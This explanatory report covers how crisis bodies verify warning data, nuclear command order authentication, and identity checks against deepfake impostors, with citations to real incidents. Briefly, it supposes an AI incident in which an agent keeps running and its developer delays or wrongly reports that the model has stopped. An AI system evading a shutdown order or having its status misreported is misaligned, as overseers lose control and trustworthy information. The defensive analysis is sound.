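Public Health England left 15,841 positive COVID-19 tests out of its daily case figures for 25 September to 2 October 2020. Laboratories had reported the results correctly, but an automatic process loaded them into spreadsheet files with a row limit, and results beyond the limit were left out. People who had tested positive still learned their results, but contact tracers received the missing cases late. A minister comparing the published total with the tracers' workload would have found that they agreed, because the same faulty transfer supplied both. Comparing the number of records the laboratories sent with the number that arrived would have exposed the gap on the first day.

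On 11 January 2023 the US Federal Aviation Administration halted domestic departures for about an hour and a half because the system that sends pilots notices of hazards, such as closed runways, had failed. Contractors had unintentionally deleted files while synchronising the main database with its backup. The backup did not help because it read the same damaged file. An older copy, kept separately and not overwritten, would be out of date but might still be intact. In the November 2026 air traffic failure, by contrast, the data broke up visibly, so controllers knew to distrust them.

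### Checks that a secretariat can run

Before an emergency, staff can trace each feed back to the person or instrument that made the original observation and note every system it passes through. Reports that share an origin count as one source, as when two ministries quote the same hospital database or five news reports rest on one post. Staff can also note who controls each feed, since the owner may have a reason to mislead. Forden doubted that a proposed US-Russian centre for sharing warning data would reassure Moscow, because Russia would never trust the United States to report its own attack. Similarly, an AI company's assurance that its agent has stopped is useful, but the body also needs evidence from elsewhere, such as the victim's own network records.

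Each figure also needs a timestamp showing when it was observed, not when it was sent, because a frozen system can send last week's bed numbers every hour with a new date. When staff merge reports, the summary should keep the separate times. A single time of 2 p.m. would hide that one region last reported at midnight. Staff can also set an expiry time for each kind of figure, after which the display shows a blank.

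Test values are known inputs that staff send through a feed to see whether they come out unchanged. They can show that the feed is working and that no step has altered or dropped anything, but not that the original data were correct. Test values must never look like real ones, because the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 both began with material meant for testing. NORAD stopped using the attack format for its line checks and added an alarm that sounded whenever a real warning went out. It also installed a display of its outgoing messages and software that traced each one through every stage of preparation.

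To check whether warning data are true, someone has to ask a person who can directly see what the data describe. Strategic Air Command's first useful step on 3 June was to telephone NORAD. Afterwards the warning posts kept special voice circuits open all the time so that they could compare displays. A health secretariat could ring hospitals on numbers from a printed list and ask how many patients they have. The caller would not mention the figure on the screen first, because a busy clerk may simply agree with it. The secretariat would not have to ring every hospital. If someone has altered the figures of one hospital in ten, calling 20 hospitals at random gives about an 88% chance of reaching at least one with altered figures. If the telephones may be unreliable, an official can visit.

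Members should receive the results as confidence labels. According to the Pentagon talking paper *3/6 June False Indications*, NORAD attached a confidence assessment to its warnings, and after June 1980 the bomber command had orders to wait for that assessment, or for data direct from the sensors, before moving its crews. In a civilian body, a label might read "high: two unrelated sources, both under an hour old" or "low: one source, not yet checked". Each claim should have its own label, because one document may contain both solid and doubtful figures. The label must also stay with the claim each time it is copied, or ministers will receive guesses presented as facts.

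Hart and Goldwater recommended separating the officers who judge whether an attack is under way from those who respond to it, since both jobs would be done under extreme pressure. A secretariat can follow the same principle by having staff who play no part in choosing the policy label the warning data.

Brown trusted what he called human safeguards to catch the errors that machines made. The National Security Archive gives reasons for less confidence. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that defence officials blamed cheap chips and careless individuals and avoided examining their own design of the system. He also thought that the same errors could have had worse results in a political crisis or during a Soviet missile test. Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, complained at the time of complacency about false alerts. The record partly supports these critics. Each repair dealt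 with the last fault, yet another kind of false alarm came seven months after the first, and GAO found in the mid-1980s that false events were still occurring. The 1983 alarm came at what Physics Today calls a particularly tense time, three weeks after the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean passenger jet. Neither it nor the other three alarms led to a launch, but four good outcomes cannot show that the checks would always work.

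### AI-written summaries

An AI-written summary of departments' reports can also be wrong, and two studies from 2025 show what kinds of error to expect.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten AI models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models made broader claims than the originals, even when prompted to be accurate. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in human-written ones. In an emergency, this error could turn "three northern hospitals are short of oxygen" into "northern hospitals are short of oxygen", and the body might send supplies to the wrong places.

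For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC (2025) had journalists assess about 3,000 answers that AI assistants gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and major accuracy problems, including outdated information, in 20%. Companies have since replaced the models in both studies, and neither study used government situation reports, so a crisis secretariat cannot assume that these percentages apply to its own work. It would have to measure its error rate in exercises, using its own documents.

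People also make mistakes when they summarise quickly, and an AI model can go through far more reports than a tired official, so the two should be compared under the same time pressure. Whichever the body uses, each claim in the summary should cite the report it came from, and a person should check every number that affects a decision against the original. The secretariat can also ask each department to confirm its own part of the merged version, which would catch errors that nobody could see from the summary alone. Having a second AI model check the first is a weaker safeguard, because both may misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way, especially if they are copies of the same model.

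### When one source is enough

Checking warning data takes time, and sometimes there is none. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002) points out that forces planning to launch before incoming missiles land need almost automatic procedures, which leave little or no time to recognise a false alarm. A civilian body rarely has so little time, but a flood or a spreading computer attack can still do serious harm while staff make telephone calls to check the warning.

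Even without certainty, acting at once makes sense when *P* times the harm that prompt action would prevent is greater than (1 − *P*) times the harm that needless action would cause, where *P* is the probability that the warning is true. For the single alarm in the example, *P* is about 9%, so the harm prevented has to be more than about ten and a half times the harm of acting needlessly. Closing a flood barrier for an hour may easily meet that condition, while ordering a million people to leave their homes may not.

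The chance that an alarm is real also depends on how likely the event was beforehand. If the prior probability were one in ten, perhaps because a neighbouring country had already suffered the same attack, the same single alarm would mean about a 91% chance that the event was real. The body could then reasonably act without a second source, unless someone had forged the first to exploit its expectations.

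Starting the bombers' engines in June 1980 is a good example of acting on one doubtful source. Hart and Goldwater called it prudent, because the aircraft had only minutes to escape a real attack and the order did not send them on a mission, but the command still changed its rule. Comparing NORAD's figures with the direct feeds took little time, and doing it first avoided an alert that Soviet observers might have noticed. When reporters asked the Pentagon whether duty officers in Moscow could react to an American alert and set off a chain reaction, a US official could not promise that they would not. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had written to Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

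A body can often check and prepare at the same time. It takes easy, reversible steps while someone confirms the warning, and it decides in advance how long to wait for an answer. It should know beforehand what each step will trigger, so that calling a meeting does not unintentionally launch an aircraft. Public announcements need more evidence than internal preparations because frightened people may act on a warning long before a correction reaches them, as the false missile alert in Hawaii in 2018 showed.

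People grow used to false alarms, and Brown told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated ones cause a real alarm to be ignored. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers who handled the false data so well could have recognised a real attack that arrived at the same time. They noted an air of confusion after everyone had agreed that the data were wrong. An emergency body that finds a faulty feed therefore needs one person to investigate the fault while others keep watching for the danger that the feed was supposed to detect.

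## How does nuclear command get an order through and prove it genuine?

A leader's order has to reach the people who will carry it out, and they have to be able to tell it from a forgery. Nuclear forces face an extreme version of this problem. Documents released by the United States and public statements by its former officers let outsiders trace an American order most of the way from the president to a missile crew.

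### Always and never

American planners call their basic requirement "always/never". Crews must always be able to carry out a presidential launch order, whatever the conditions, and no weapon may ever launch or detonate by accident or without the president's authority. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, call this a difficult balance because the two aims oppose each other. A lock that stops a disloyal crew also stops a loyal one that has lost the code. Extra crews and transmitters make it more likely that someone can act on a real order, but they could also act on a false one.

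Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles. According to *All the King's Weapons*, a report for the Federation of American Scientists (Knight-Boyle, 2025), each crew checks the order for itself and votes to launch by turning its keys at the appointed time. Two votes are enough to launch the missiles, so a launch would go ahead even if the other three crews refused.

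Invented figures show why planners might settle on two. Suppose an attack leaves each crew with a 50% chance of being able to vote, each crew has a one in 1,000 chance of voting when it should not, and the crews are independent.

| Votes needed | Chance that a real order works | Chance of a wrongful launch |
|---|---|---|
| One | 97% | 1 in 200 |
| Two | 81% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Three | 50% | 1 in 100 million |

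Requiring a second vote makes a wrongful launch 500 times rarer but lowers the chance that a real order works by 16 percentage points. Requiring a third lowers that chance further, by almost twice as much. These figures assume that crews make errors independently. A forged order good enough to fool one crew would probably reach all five, so voting gives little protection against forgery, and the system also needs checks on the message itself.

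### Identifying the president

President Kennedy realized in 1962 that there was no settled way for him to prove his identity when giving an order. The Nuclear Museum quotes him asking, "How would the person who received my instructions verify them?" By May 1963, a military aide was following him with a briefcase, later nicknamed the "football", which holds the president's strike options and secure communications equipment.

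The president also carries a plastic card known as the "biscuit", which holds a random code that the National Security Agency generates daily. An officer at the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon issues a challenge, and the president answers by reading letters from the card. This identity check, called challenge and response, relies on a question that only the holder of a shared secret can answer, so the officer does not have to recognise the president's voice. The card does not launch anything, although many people think it holds "the nuclear codes".

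Presidents have been careless with the card that holds their codes. Knight-Boyle repeats reports that Bill Clinton lost his codes for months, and that the FBI recovered Ronald Reagan's from a hospital bin after the attempt on his life in 1981. A lost card is more likely to shut out the real president than to let in an impostor, because whoever found it would also need to reach the command centre by a channel its officers trusted. A daily test call would have exposed Clinton's loss within a day.

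The card proves the president's identity but doesn't show whether the decision is wise. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), neither the military nor Congress can overrule a presidential launch order. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would join a "decision conference" to authenticate the order and make sure the president was fully informed, but the president does not need his agreement.

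Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, which now runs American nuclear operations, told Knight-Boyle that officers who received an order out of the blue would ask why. They also have a legal duty to refuse an unlawful order. The political scientist Peter Feaver told the Senate in 2017 that the president would need many people's cooperation and that their questions would slow the process. These checks are less reassuring when, in Feaver's terms, the military wakes the president rather than the president waking the military. If missiles appeared to be on the way, the president would have less than ten minutes to decide, and the false alarms described earlier show how wrong the information could be.

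### A message of about 150 characters

The president normally chooses from a book of options that military planners have prepared and lawyers have reviewed. Jimmy Carter complained that the original version was too dense to use quickly, and staff later shortened it to a list that a former aide to Clinton compared to a diner's breakfast menu. Because the plans already specify the targets and weapons, a short reference can identify a whole operation.

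The Pentagon command centre turns the president's choice into an Emergency Action Message, a coded order in a fixed format. It is reportedly about 150 characters long and contains the chosen plan, the launch time, codes that prove the order is genuine and codes that unlock the weapons. Staff could send it about a minute after the president gave the order. The fixed format protects against misunderstanding because crews look for known items in known places and don't have to interpret a commander's wording.

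A short message is also easier to get through a bad connection. On a link that carries only 50 bits a second, 150 characters take 24 seconds at eight bits each, while a page of 2,000 characters takes more than five minutes. If interference corrupts 1% of characters at random, the short message arrives intact about 22% of the time. Sending it ten times raises the chance that at least one copy arrives intact to about 92%. The full page would arrive intact roughly once in 500 million attempts. Error-correcting codes, which add spare characters so that a receiver can repair damage, would improve these odds but make the message longer.

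### What the crew checks

When a launch crew receives the message, it opens a locked safe, takes out a sealed card called an authenticator, and compares the codes on the card with those in the order. An outsider who knew the format and could transmit on the right frequency would still lack the matching codes. The seal and the safe protect against insiders, because an officer cannot read the codes in advance without leaving evidence.

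An authenticator shows only that a message came from someone who had the codes, so it fails if a thief copies the codes where staff produce them. It also works only if the crew insists on a valid one, even under pressure or when the rest of the message looks right.

The two-person rule protects against a single officer who is disloyal, unwell or mistaken, but not against people who agree to break it together. It requires two qualified people to watch each other whenever they are near nuclear weapons or their controls. On land, both members of a crew turn their keys together. On a submarine, the captain and the executive officer open a safe to get the key that fires the missiles, and a launch reportedly needs four people.

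Missile crews have sometimes broken the two-person rule for ordinary reasons. Blair (2015), a scholar of nuclear command and former launch crew member, wrote that for years missile officers slept on duty in violation of the rule and the Air Force ignored it. He also cited a list of nearly 1,500 reportable incidents involving Air Force nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013. The list includes mechanical faults as well as deliberate breaches of safety rules, so it does not show how often crews broke the two-person rule.

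Unlock codes stop a crew from launching without an order, even if both officers want to. The missiles do not respond to the keys until the crew enters a code, which it receives only in the launch message. Blair claimed that on Minuteman land-based missiles this lock gave no protection until 1977, because the code was eight zeros and every crew knew it.

The Air Force denied to Congress that anyone had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman. Blair responded by citing the Air Force's own manuals. A 1973 edition gives eight zeros as the normal setting, and the launch checklist has no step for entering a code. A revised checklist from March 1978 includes that step. These documents strongly support his claim that crews did not need a secret code to launch. His statement that the switches stayed at zero during a launch sequence relies partly on his memory of the job.

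Blair traces the 1977 change to Strategic Air Command's wish to save money by employing fewer crews. Each crew would then be on duty more often, so the command decided to let one officer sleep during a shift. To make up for weakening the two-person rule, it removed the code from the control centre and arranged for headquarters to send it with the order. The navy took until 1997 to close a similar gap. Until the Pentagon finished fitting coded controls to all submarine missiles that year, submarine crews who had lost contact with their commanders were still technically able to launch.

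A crew that needs a code from headquarters to unlock a weapon cannot use it if the code fails to arrive. Each added safeguard against unauthorized use therefore makes carrying out a genuine order depend more on communications.

### Getting the message through a damaged network

The United States sends the message over telephone lines, undersea cables, satellites and radio at once, and aircraft can take over if ground centres fail. The Minimum Essential Emergency Communications Network must keep working when most other systems have stopped. At the least, it has to carry orders one way to the nuclear forces through severe jamming and after nuclear explosions. In 1994 its equipment included small receivers for bombers, high-power transmitters for a flying command post and dual-band receivers for missile control centres.

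Nuclear command uses several radio links that fail for different reasons, so an attacker would have to defeat all of them to cut off communication. High-frequency radio reaches distant aircraft by bouncing off the upper atmosphere, which nuclear explosions can disturb. Very low frequency signals carry little data, but they travel far and penetrate a short distance into seawater, so submerged submarines can receive them. Satellites that use extremely high frequencies can send narrow beams that are hard to jam, though an enemy could attack the satellites or their ground stations. An aircraft can communicate directly with missile silos by ultra-high-frequency radio, but only while it is roughly within line of sight.

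One-way broadcast suits submarines especially well because they can listen without transmitting and giving away their position. But the sender does not know who has received the order, so commanders repeat it over several routes and rely on drilled crews to know what to do without asking.

Two kinds of aircraft back up the command centres. The E-4B, a converted Boeing 747, can serve as a flying headquarters for the president and defense secretary. Cortino and Murphy say one is always in the air, while Knight-Boyle says one is always ready to take off within minutes. Either arrangement makes the headquarters harder to destroy, but an aircraft on the ground needs enough warning to escape. The E-6B, a converted Boeing 707, relays orders to submarines and can launch land-based missiles itself if their control centres are out of action. An attacker trying to disarm the missiles would therefore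 have to target each silo, not just the control centres.

During the Cold War the Air Force also had a rocket that could broadcast launch codes from high above the earth if other channels failed. It shared little with cables and ground transmitters, but it carried the same kind of short message. Because the format and checks were the same on every channel, crews did not need a different procedure for each.

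### How reliable is it?

Strategic Command tests the chain but keeps most of the results secret. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, studied a 2020 instruction that the command partly released after a freedom of information request. The instruction covers the steps from transmission to weapon release, including receipt, decoding, authentication and unlocking. Where feasible, missile test flights should begin with an exercise version of the emergency message. The Air Force also rehearses launches electronically twice a year, stopping just before a missile would fire.

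For the radio link between airborne command posts and missile silos, the command grades a connection rate of 99% over a year as fully satisfactory and anything below 96% as unacceptable. The number of tests the armed services must run and how confident they must be in the results are censored. The actual reliability figures are also secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the system meets the standard.

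Hayes objects that the command calculates the reliability of weapons separately from the reliability of the order to use them. In his example, a missile works 90% of the time and a crew receives and acts on a valid order 85% of the time, so the chance that both go right is 76.5%. He argues that reporting the 90% figure could make commanders, and especially a president, too confident in using nuclear weapons. The arithmetic is sound if the two failures are independent. His claim about presidents is more speculative, since he has no evidence that any president has relied on these numbers.

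Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defense secretary, raised a deeper objection. In a 1987 chapter that Hayes summarises, from a volume Carter edited with John Steinbruner and Charles Zraket, he argued that no single percentage can describe the network in a nuclear war. Connections would come and go in ways that peacetime tests could not reproduce, as aircraft flew in and out of radio range, batteries and generator fuel ran out, and satellites lost their ground stations. Operators would also try to improvise, but the network discourages improvisation because a flexible crew is harder to protect against a false order. Better equipment cannot fully resolve this conflict between the two halves of "always/never".

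General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress in 2019 that he had never lost connection with the nuclear force in 27 months. He added that he could not really explain why, because engineers had built the system 50 years earlier in separate pieces. His record shows that the network copes well with ordinary faults, but it is little evidence of how the network would perform in an attack.

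### Replacing old equipment

The United States is now rebuilding much of this network. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) reports that the network has about 250 separate systems by some estimates, and that the Congressional Budget Office expects maintaining and modernising them to cost $154 billion between 2025 and 2034. Gebara (2026), testifying to Congress for the Air Force, described a programme that covers everything from the weapons to the command network. GAO notes that most American nuclear capabilities date from the Cold War and that their replacements have run into difficulties.

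The Minimum Essential Emergency Communications Network has already changed several times. By 2006 the Air Force had replaced an older low-frequency system in its missile control centres with equipment for both satellite signals and very low frequency radio. The next set of changes affects the aircraft and satellites that carry its messages:

- The Air Force plans to replace the E-4B with the E-4C in the mid to late 2030s.
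- The Navy is developing the E-130J to relay orders to submarines, and is extending the life of the E-6B until the 2038 financial year.
- The Space Force is developing a successor to its current hardened communications satellites.

The E-130J will not take over the E-6B's other job of launching land-based missiles, for which the Air Force is planning a separate programme. If that programme produces a different aircraft, a fault that grounds one fleet would no longer stop both jobs, but the military would have another type of aircraft to buy, maintain and crew.

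Modern equipment also brings new risks. The old network had little connection to the internet, which made it hard to hack, and Knight-Boyle expects its exposure to grow as the Pentagon modernises it. Cortino and Murphy say that some of the internet-like networks now replacing it may not have been tested in every kind of damaged environment. The old systems also share no single operating system or programming language, which may have helped protect them, because one software flaw is less likely to disable them all. But this variety is why commanders find the network so hard to understand.

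Congress requires the Pentagon to assess every year how well the network resists cyberattack. It also ordered an independent review of the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons and their command systems in its defence law for the 2022 financial year. In the 2025 law, it stated as policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks that confirm a communication comes from the command authorities. The policy does not bar AI elsewhere in the network, and Strategic Command has said it will use AI to speed up human decisions while keeping a person involved.

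### What an AI emergency would have in common with this

An emergency decision body dealing with an AI incident might need to order a developer to suspend a model, a data centre to disconnect from the internet or a grid operator to switch to manual control. Few of these organisations would have rehearsed such an order, and the decision body might be improvising it.

If none of the prepared options suits a crisis, Strategic Command can draw up a new one, a process it calls adaptive planning. Planners can do this fairly quickly for a small number of weapons, but not for a strike with hundreds of weapons and entirely new objectives. Lawyers still have to review the new option, though faster than usual. Kehler used to prepare his staff for surprise by giving them exercises on scenarios that their guidance did not cover.

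A civilian body could prepare its own short menu of the actions it is most likely to need. Each entry would list who must act, what they must do, which law allows it and how to undo it. Recipients would keep printed copies. In an emergency, the body could send an entry number, site, start time, expiry time and code in a message about as long as an Emergency Action Message. Preparing the menu would also expose legal disputes before they could delay an urgent order.

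Some orders would still be new and long. A recipient can check a long order against a short message that includes the order's digital fingerprint, a string of characters that a computer calculates from the text. A common method produces 64 characters, and changing one word of the order gives a completely different string. The body could send the fingerprint and a code over its most dependable channel and the full order over any channel that worked. The recipient would then know whether the order was intact. This needs a trustworthy computer at each end, and it doesn't help a recipient who never gets the full order.

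Codes issued in advance would also be useful, but they are harder to manage among many organisations than among vetted military crews. If 200 organisations hold the same codes and each has a 1% chance of leaking them in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 87%. Whoever obtained the codes could forge an order to all the others. Giving each organisation different codes limits the damage, but the body has to send 200 separate messages, which would take 80 minutes over the slow link in the earlier example. With a digital signature, the body can send everyone the same message, and recipients can check the signature but cannot produce it. This works as long as the computers are working and the signing key is secret.

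An attacker cannot copy paper codes through the network. Nuclear crews receive orders on dedicated equipment, while a company would probably read them on the same office computers that the AI incident might have compromised. A person with a printed card can check a message against it even if only the screen still works. The card is useless if it is locked in an absent colleague's office, so the body would have to test regularly that recipients can find it.

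The two-person rule is easy to apply in the body's own secretariat. One official could write the order and another could compare it with the recorded decision before they released it together. This would catch a wrong site number as well as a dishonest official. The rule is harder to require at the receiving end, where a small company may have only one engineer on duty at night. For the most dangerous actions, the company could name a second person to telephone, but for other actions it may be better to accept one person's check than to delay an order until morning.

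Several independent routes for orders are as valuable to civilians as to submarines. An emergency body might send an order to a grid operator by email, telephone and radio, in the same format each time. It has to check beforehand which dependencies those channels share.

One-way broadcast suits civilian emergency bodies less well. A missile crew already has everything it needs to carry out an order, but a grid operator might know that the line it has been told to disconnect also supplies a hospital, and it needs a way to tell the body that issued the order. Civilian orders should therefore be easier to question than nuclear ones, provided that recipients who cannot get through know whether to proceed or wait.

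Nobody can recall a missile after launch, but a data centre that disconnects from the internet by mistake can usually reconnect, so many civilian orders can have lighter checks than nuclear ones. Giving civilian orders an expiry time would further limit the harm, because a forged or mistaken order would lapse unless renewed.

Nuclear command relies on most crews being loyal and on weapons responding correctly to the keys. In an AI emergency, the order may go to the developer whose system is causing the harm. The developer may have a commercial reason to delay, or it may obey promptly and wrongly believe that the model has stopped. The decision body would again need outside confirmation, perhaps from a grid operator who can see whether the data centre's power use has fallen.

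## How can members prove who they are when voices and faces can be faked?

Members of an emergency decision body usually accept a colleague on a call because they know the face or the voice, and AI can now imitate both. Members therefore need to prove their identity with something that an imitator cannot copy from public recordings, such as a secret or a physical device. A missile crew similarly checks an order against the codes on a sealed card and does not need to recognise anyone.

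### Meetings staffed by impostors

In January 2024 Hong Kong police learned that a fake video call had cost Arup, a British engineering group, about HK$200 million ($25.6 million). According to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator, a fraudster posing as the chief financial officer emailed an employee and invited him to a group video conference about confidential transactions. Police told RTHK (2024), the city's public broadcaster, that he was the only real person on the call. Fortune (2024) reported that he put aside his initial suspicions, made 15 transfers and discovered the fraud only when he checked with head office in Britain.

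In a Hong Kong deepfake scam, fraudsters recorded the video meeting beforehand, so nobody on the screen could answer questions. The fake executive gave instructions and ended the call in a hurry, according to The Standard's *HKs first deepfake video conference scam involving HK200 million*. A question about last week's work would probably have exposed him. Such questions are a weaker test now. In ITPro's *Deepfake voice calls are taking off, here’s what to do*, security consultant Tracey Hannan-Jones says that attackers can clone a voice live and respond to questions during the call.

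A fraud in Singapore in May 2026 imitated a government crisis meeting. A businessman received a WhatsApp message in the name of the Cabinet Secretary, then an invitation to a Zoom conference on the Strait of Hormuz. CNA's *Police obtain footage of fake Zoom meeting in scam impersonating PM Wong* lists those who seemed to attend, among them Prime Minister Lawrence Wong, Singapore's president and Canada's foreign minister. The fake prime minister acknowledged the businessman during the meeting. The fraudsters also sent a guarantee letter with a forged signature and had him sign a secrecy agreement, according to The Independent Singapore's *SPF*. He transferred at least S$4.9 million (US$3.8 million) before he contacted the real Cabinet Secretary and learned of the fraud.

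Police later found that the speakers' lips in the footage did not match their words and that all the speech came from one account. But the police had a recording to study and already knew it was fake. The single account is the more useful clue for a secretariat, because staff can check which account is transmitting without judging anyone's face.

Senior people can be fooled too. In 2026 fraudsters took €95 million from Fideuram, an Italian private bank, after its chairman received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from the parent group's chief executive. A phone call in a lawyer's cloned voice then persuaded him, according to Biometric Update's *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud*, which relays a Reuters report. Authorities have recovered about €53 million.

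ITPro's *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys* describes another case involving a false lawyer, in which three people were charged in the US over frauds worth $129 million. Prosecutors allege that the group posed as chief executives and told employees to contact outside lawyers, whom its members also impersonated. One kept a handwritten script for persuading victims not to talk to their colleagues. In both cases, the victim heard from two people who seemed unconnected, but the same criminals had arranged both contacts.

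Impostors who imitate officials may want access more than money. In May 2025 the FBI warned that people posing as senior US officials were sending texts and AI-generated voice messages to build rapport with recipients before getting into their personal accounts, according to *Deepfake voice*, a glossary entry by the security company Avatier. The following month an impostor used AI to pose as Secretary of State Marco Rubio on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, according to a State Department cable that The Washington Post obtained.

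An attacker who takes over an account does not need to imitate anyone's voice, because the messages come from the right account in an existing conversation. NASCUS's *Recent Cybersecurity Alerts* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that Russian intelligence services were trying to trick users of commercial messaging apps, including current and former US officials.

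### The right identity in the wrong meeting

In March 2025 senior US officials used a Signal group to discuss imminent air strikes on the Houthi movement in Yemen. Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor of The Atlantic, then revealed that he had been reading the messages because Mike Waltz, the national security adviser, had added him to the group. The Guardian later reported that Waltz's phone had Goldberg's number saved under the name of a White House spokesman.

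Even a perfect test for cloned voices would have passed Goldberg, because nobody had faked anything. The app delivered every message securely, but a contact list contained an error. The officials needed a check on whether each participant was entitled to take part.

Such a check is simple if someone is assigned to do it. The secretariat keeps a list of members and invited experts, compares it with the accounts in the meeting, and removes any account not on the list before the discussion starts. A silent participant with unfamiliar initials is much easier to overlook than a stranger at a table, so the chair can also call the roll to let members hear who else is present.

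The membership of bodies such as COBR changes with the crisis, so a scientist whom the secretariat called an hour ago may have no code or device to prove their identity. An official who knows the scientist personally could vouch for them by telephone, or the scientist could show a passport at a government office and join from there.

### How well can people and software spot fakes?

Listeners are only somewhat better than chance at recognizing AI-generated voices. In *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), volunteers who heard a clone and a recording of the person it imitated judged them to be the same speaker about 80% of the time. When they heard a single recording, they correctly identified an AI-generated voice about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

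Video gives little more help. *Human Performance in Detecting Deepfakes* (Diel et al., 2024) pooled 56 papers and found that people were right about 57% of the time with video and 62% with audio, but the margins of error were so wide that neither result was clearly better than guessing. Most such experiments use short clips of strangers. Members who have worked together for years may do better, but they may also be less suspicious.

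A more alarming figure comes from Doppel, a company that sells protection against such attacks. Its co-founder told CBS News that only 8% of people in a test realised that an AI agent was calling them (*AI deepfakes pose risks to consumers, voters and others, security experts warn*, 2026). The article gives no details of how Doppel ran the test. Officials who had reason to be on guard might answer differently from people who did not expect an AI agent.

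Detection software works well on fakes like those used to build it and much worse on unfamiliar ones. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested existing detectors on 45 hours of video and 56.5 hours of audio that had circulated in 2024. Open-source detectors scored 50% lower on video and 48% lower on audio than on earlier benchmarks, on a standard measure of accuracy. Commercial detectors did better but did not match trained forensic analysts. Both the fakes and the detectors have since improved, so these figures are a poor guide to any particular product in 2026.

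Even a much better detector would work poorly in a meeting. If it caught 90% of fakes and wrongly flagged 5% of real people, it would flag at least one person in about 40% of calls with ten real members. If one participant in 1,000 were an impostor, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. Staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms, or the meeting would keep stopping to question genuine ministers.

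Fakes are harder to detect in an emergency. A weak connection blurs video and breaks up sound, which hides the flaws that people and software look for, and attackers can add noise on purpose. A real member calling from a car over a bad line may seem more suspicious than a well-made fake. An attacker can also buy the same detector and adjust the fake until it passes. Detection is still useful for flagging calls that need further checks, as long as passing never counts as proof of identity.

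### Calling back and code words

The easiest check is to end the call and ring the person on a number the group already holds. Cyprus Mail's *Police warn of AI deepfake scams as relatives, friends impersonated* (2026) relays this advice from an Interpol campaign. It works because an impostor cannot normally answer the real minister's telephone. The number has to come from a list that staff made before the emergency. In the $129 million case, the victims who contacted the lawyers were following the impostors' directions.

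Calling a member back shows only that someone answered at the right number. That person could be a thief who stole the phone, or a criminal who persuaded the phone company to move the number to another SIM card. Calling 12 members at two minutes each would also take one official 24 minutes, so it makes sense for three officials to split the list and finish in eight.

Spoken code words need no equipment and work over a bad line. Each member agrees on a word with the secretariat beforehand and says it when joining. Anyone who overhears the word can use it later (a replay attack), so each word should be accepted only once. Giving everyone the same word is worse than reusing individual words, because a single leak would let an impostor pose as any member.

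The secretariat also has to prove its identity to members, because an impostor who obtains a member's code word could use it to join a real meeting. In the Singapore case the impostors were hosting the meeting, so a minister in the businessman's place would have given his code word to a false chairman.

### Challenge and response

The Pentagon's command centre identifies the president by challenge and response, which reveals only part of a shared secret each time. A civilian body could give each member a printed card with a grid of 100 cells, each holding two random digits. The secretariat asks for two cells, perhaps F7 and B2, and the member reads out the four digits. An impostor without the card has a one in 10,000 chance of guessing them, and an eavesdropper learns only two cells.

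If the secretariat chose cells at random each time without crossing any out, an eavesdropper who had overheard ten checks could know 20 cells and would then have about a 4% chance of being able to answer the next challenge. After 25 checks, that chance could be about 25%. Crossing out each cell after use removes this risk, but the card then lasts for only 50 checks.

When no card is available, a question about a shared memory can help. It is less secure than a card because the answer may be in emails, diaries or photographs that an attacker has already stolen, and an AI system can search them during the conversation.

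An impostor can also defeat a card by relaying the question. While the secretariat waits, an accomplice calls the real minister, claims to be the secretariat and asks for F7 and B2. Challenging the secretariat in return does not prevent this, because someone in the middle can relay both sets of answers and then alter whatever follows. Members can make relaying much harder by answering challenges only on calls they have placed to a known number.

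### One-time codes and the arithmetic of guessing

A one-time code is a short number that works once or for a short period. A phone app can calculate it from a stored secret and the time, usually producing a new six-digit code every 30 seconds. Other systems send the code by text message, which exposes it to anyone who has taken over the member's phone number.

Short codes are easy to read aloud and also easier to guess. If a code has *d* digits, one guess succeeds with probability 1 in 10^*d*, and the chance that at least one of *n* independent guesses succeeds is

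1 − (1 − 1/10^*d*)^*n*

| Length of code | 3 guesses | 100 guesses | 10,000 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 digits | 0.03% | 1% | 63% |
| 6 digits | 0.0003% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 8 digits | 0.000003% | 0.0001% | 0.01% |

A four-digit code is quite safe against someone who gets three tries but almost useless against a program that gets thousands, so systems limit attempts. The limit has to cover the whole group, because an attacker who gets three tries at each of 40 members has 120 tries in all.

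A limit on wrong guesses also lets an attacker lock real members out. Three wrong guesses in each member's name would shut out the whole group minutes before a meeting. After the third failure, staff should call the member back instead of blocking them until someone resets the account.

Limiting the number of guesses doesn't help if a member gives the code away. An attacker can copy the log-in page, wait for the member to type in the six-digit code, and enter it on the real page before the 30 seconds are up.

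### Hardware keys

A hardware key is a small device that plugs into a computer or touches a phone, and it holds a secret that never leaves it. When a member logs in, the website sends a random challenge, and the key returns an answer that depends on the secret, the challenge and the website's address. A fake page has a different address, so any answer it collects is useless on the real site, even if the member doesn't notice the difference.

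This makes a hardware key the strongest everyday check for entering an online meeting, but it cannot verify a voice on an ordinary telephone line. It also confirms only that someone has the key, so it should require a PIN. Members need a spare in case they leave the first at home. If an attacker controls a member's laptop, the attacker can act through the session once the member signs in with the key.

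### Message authentication codes

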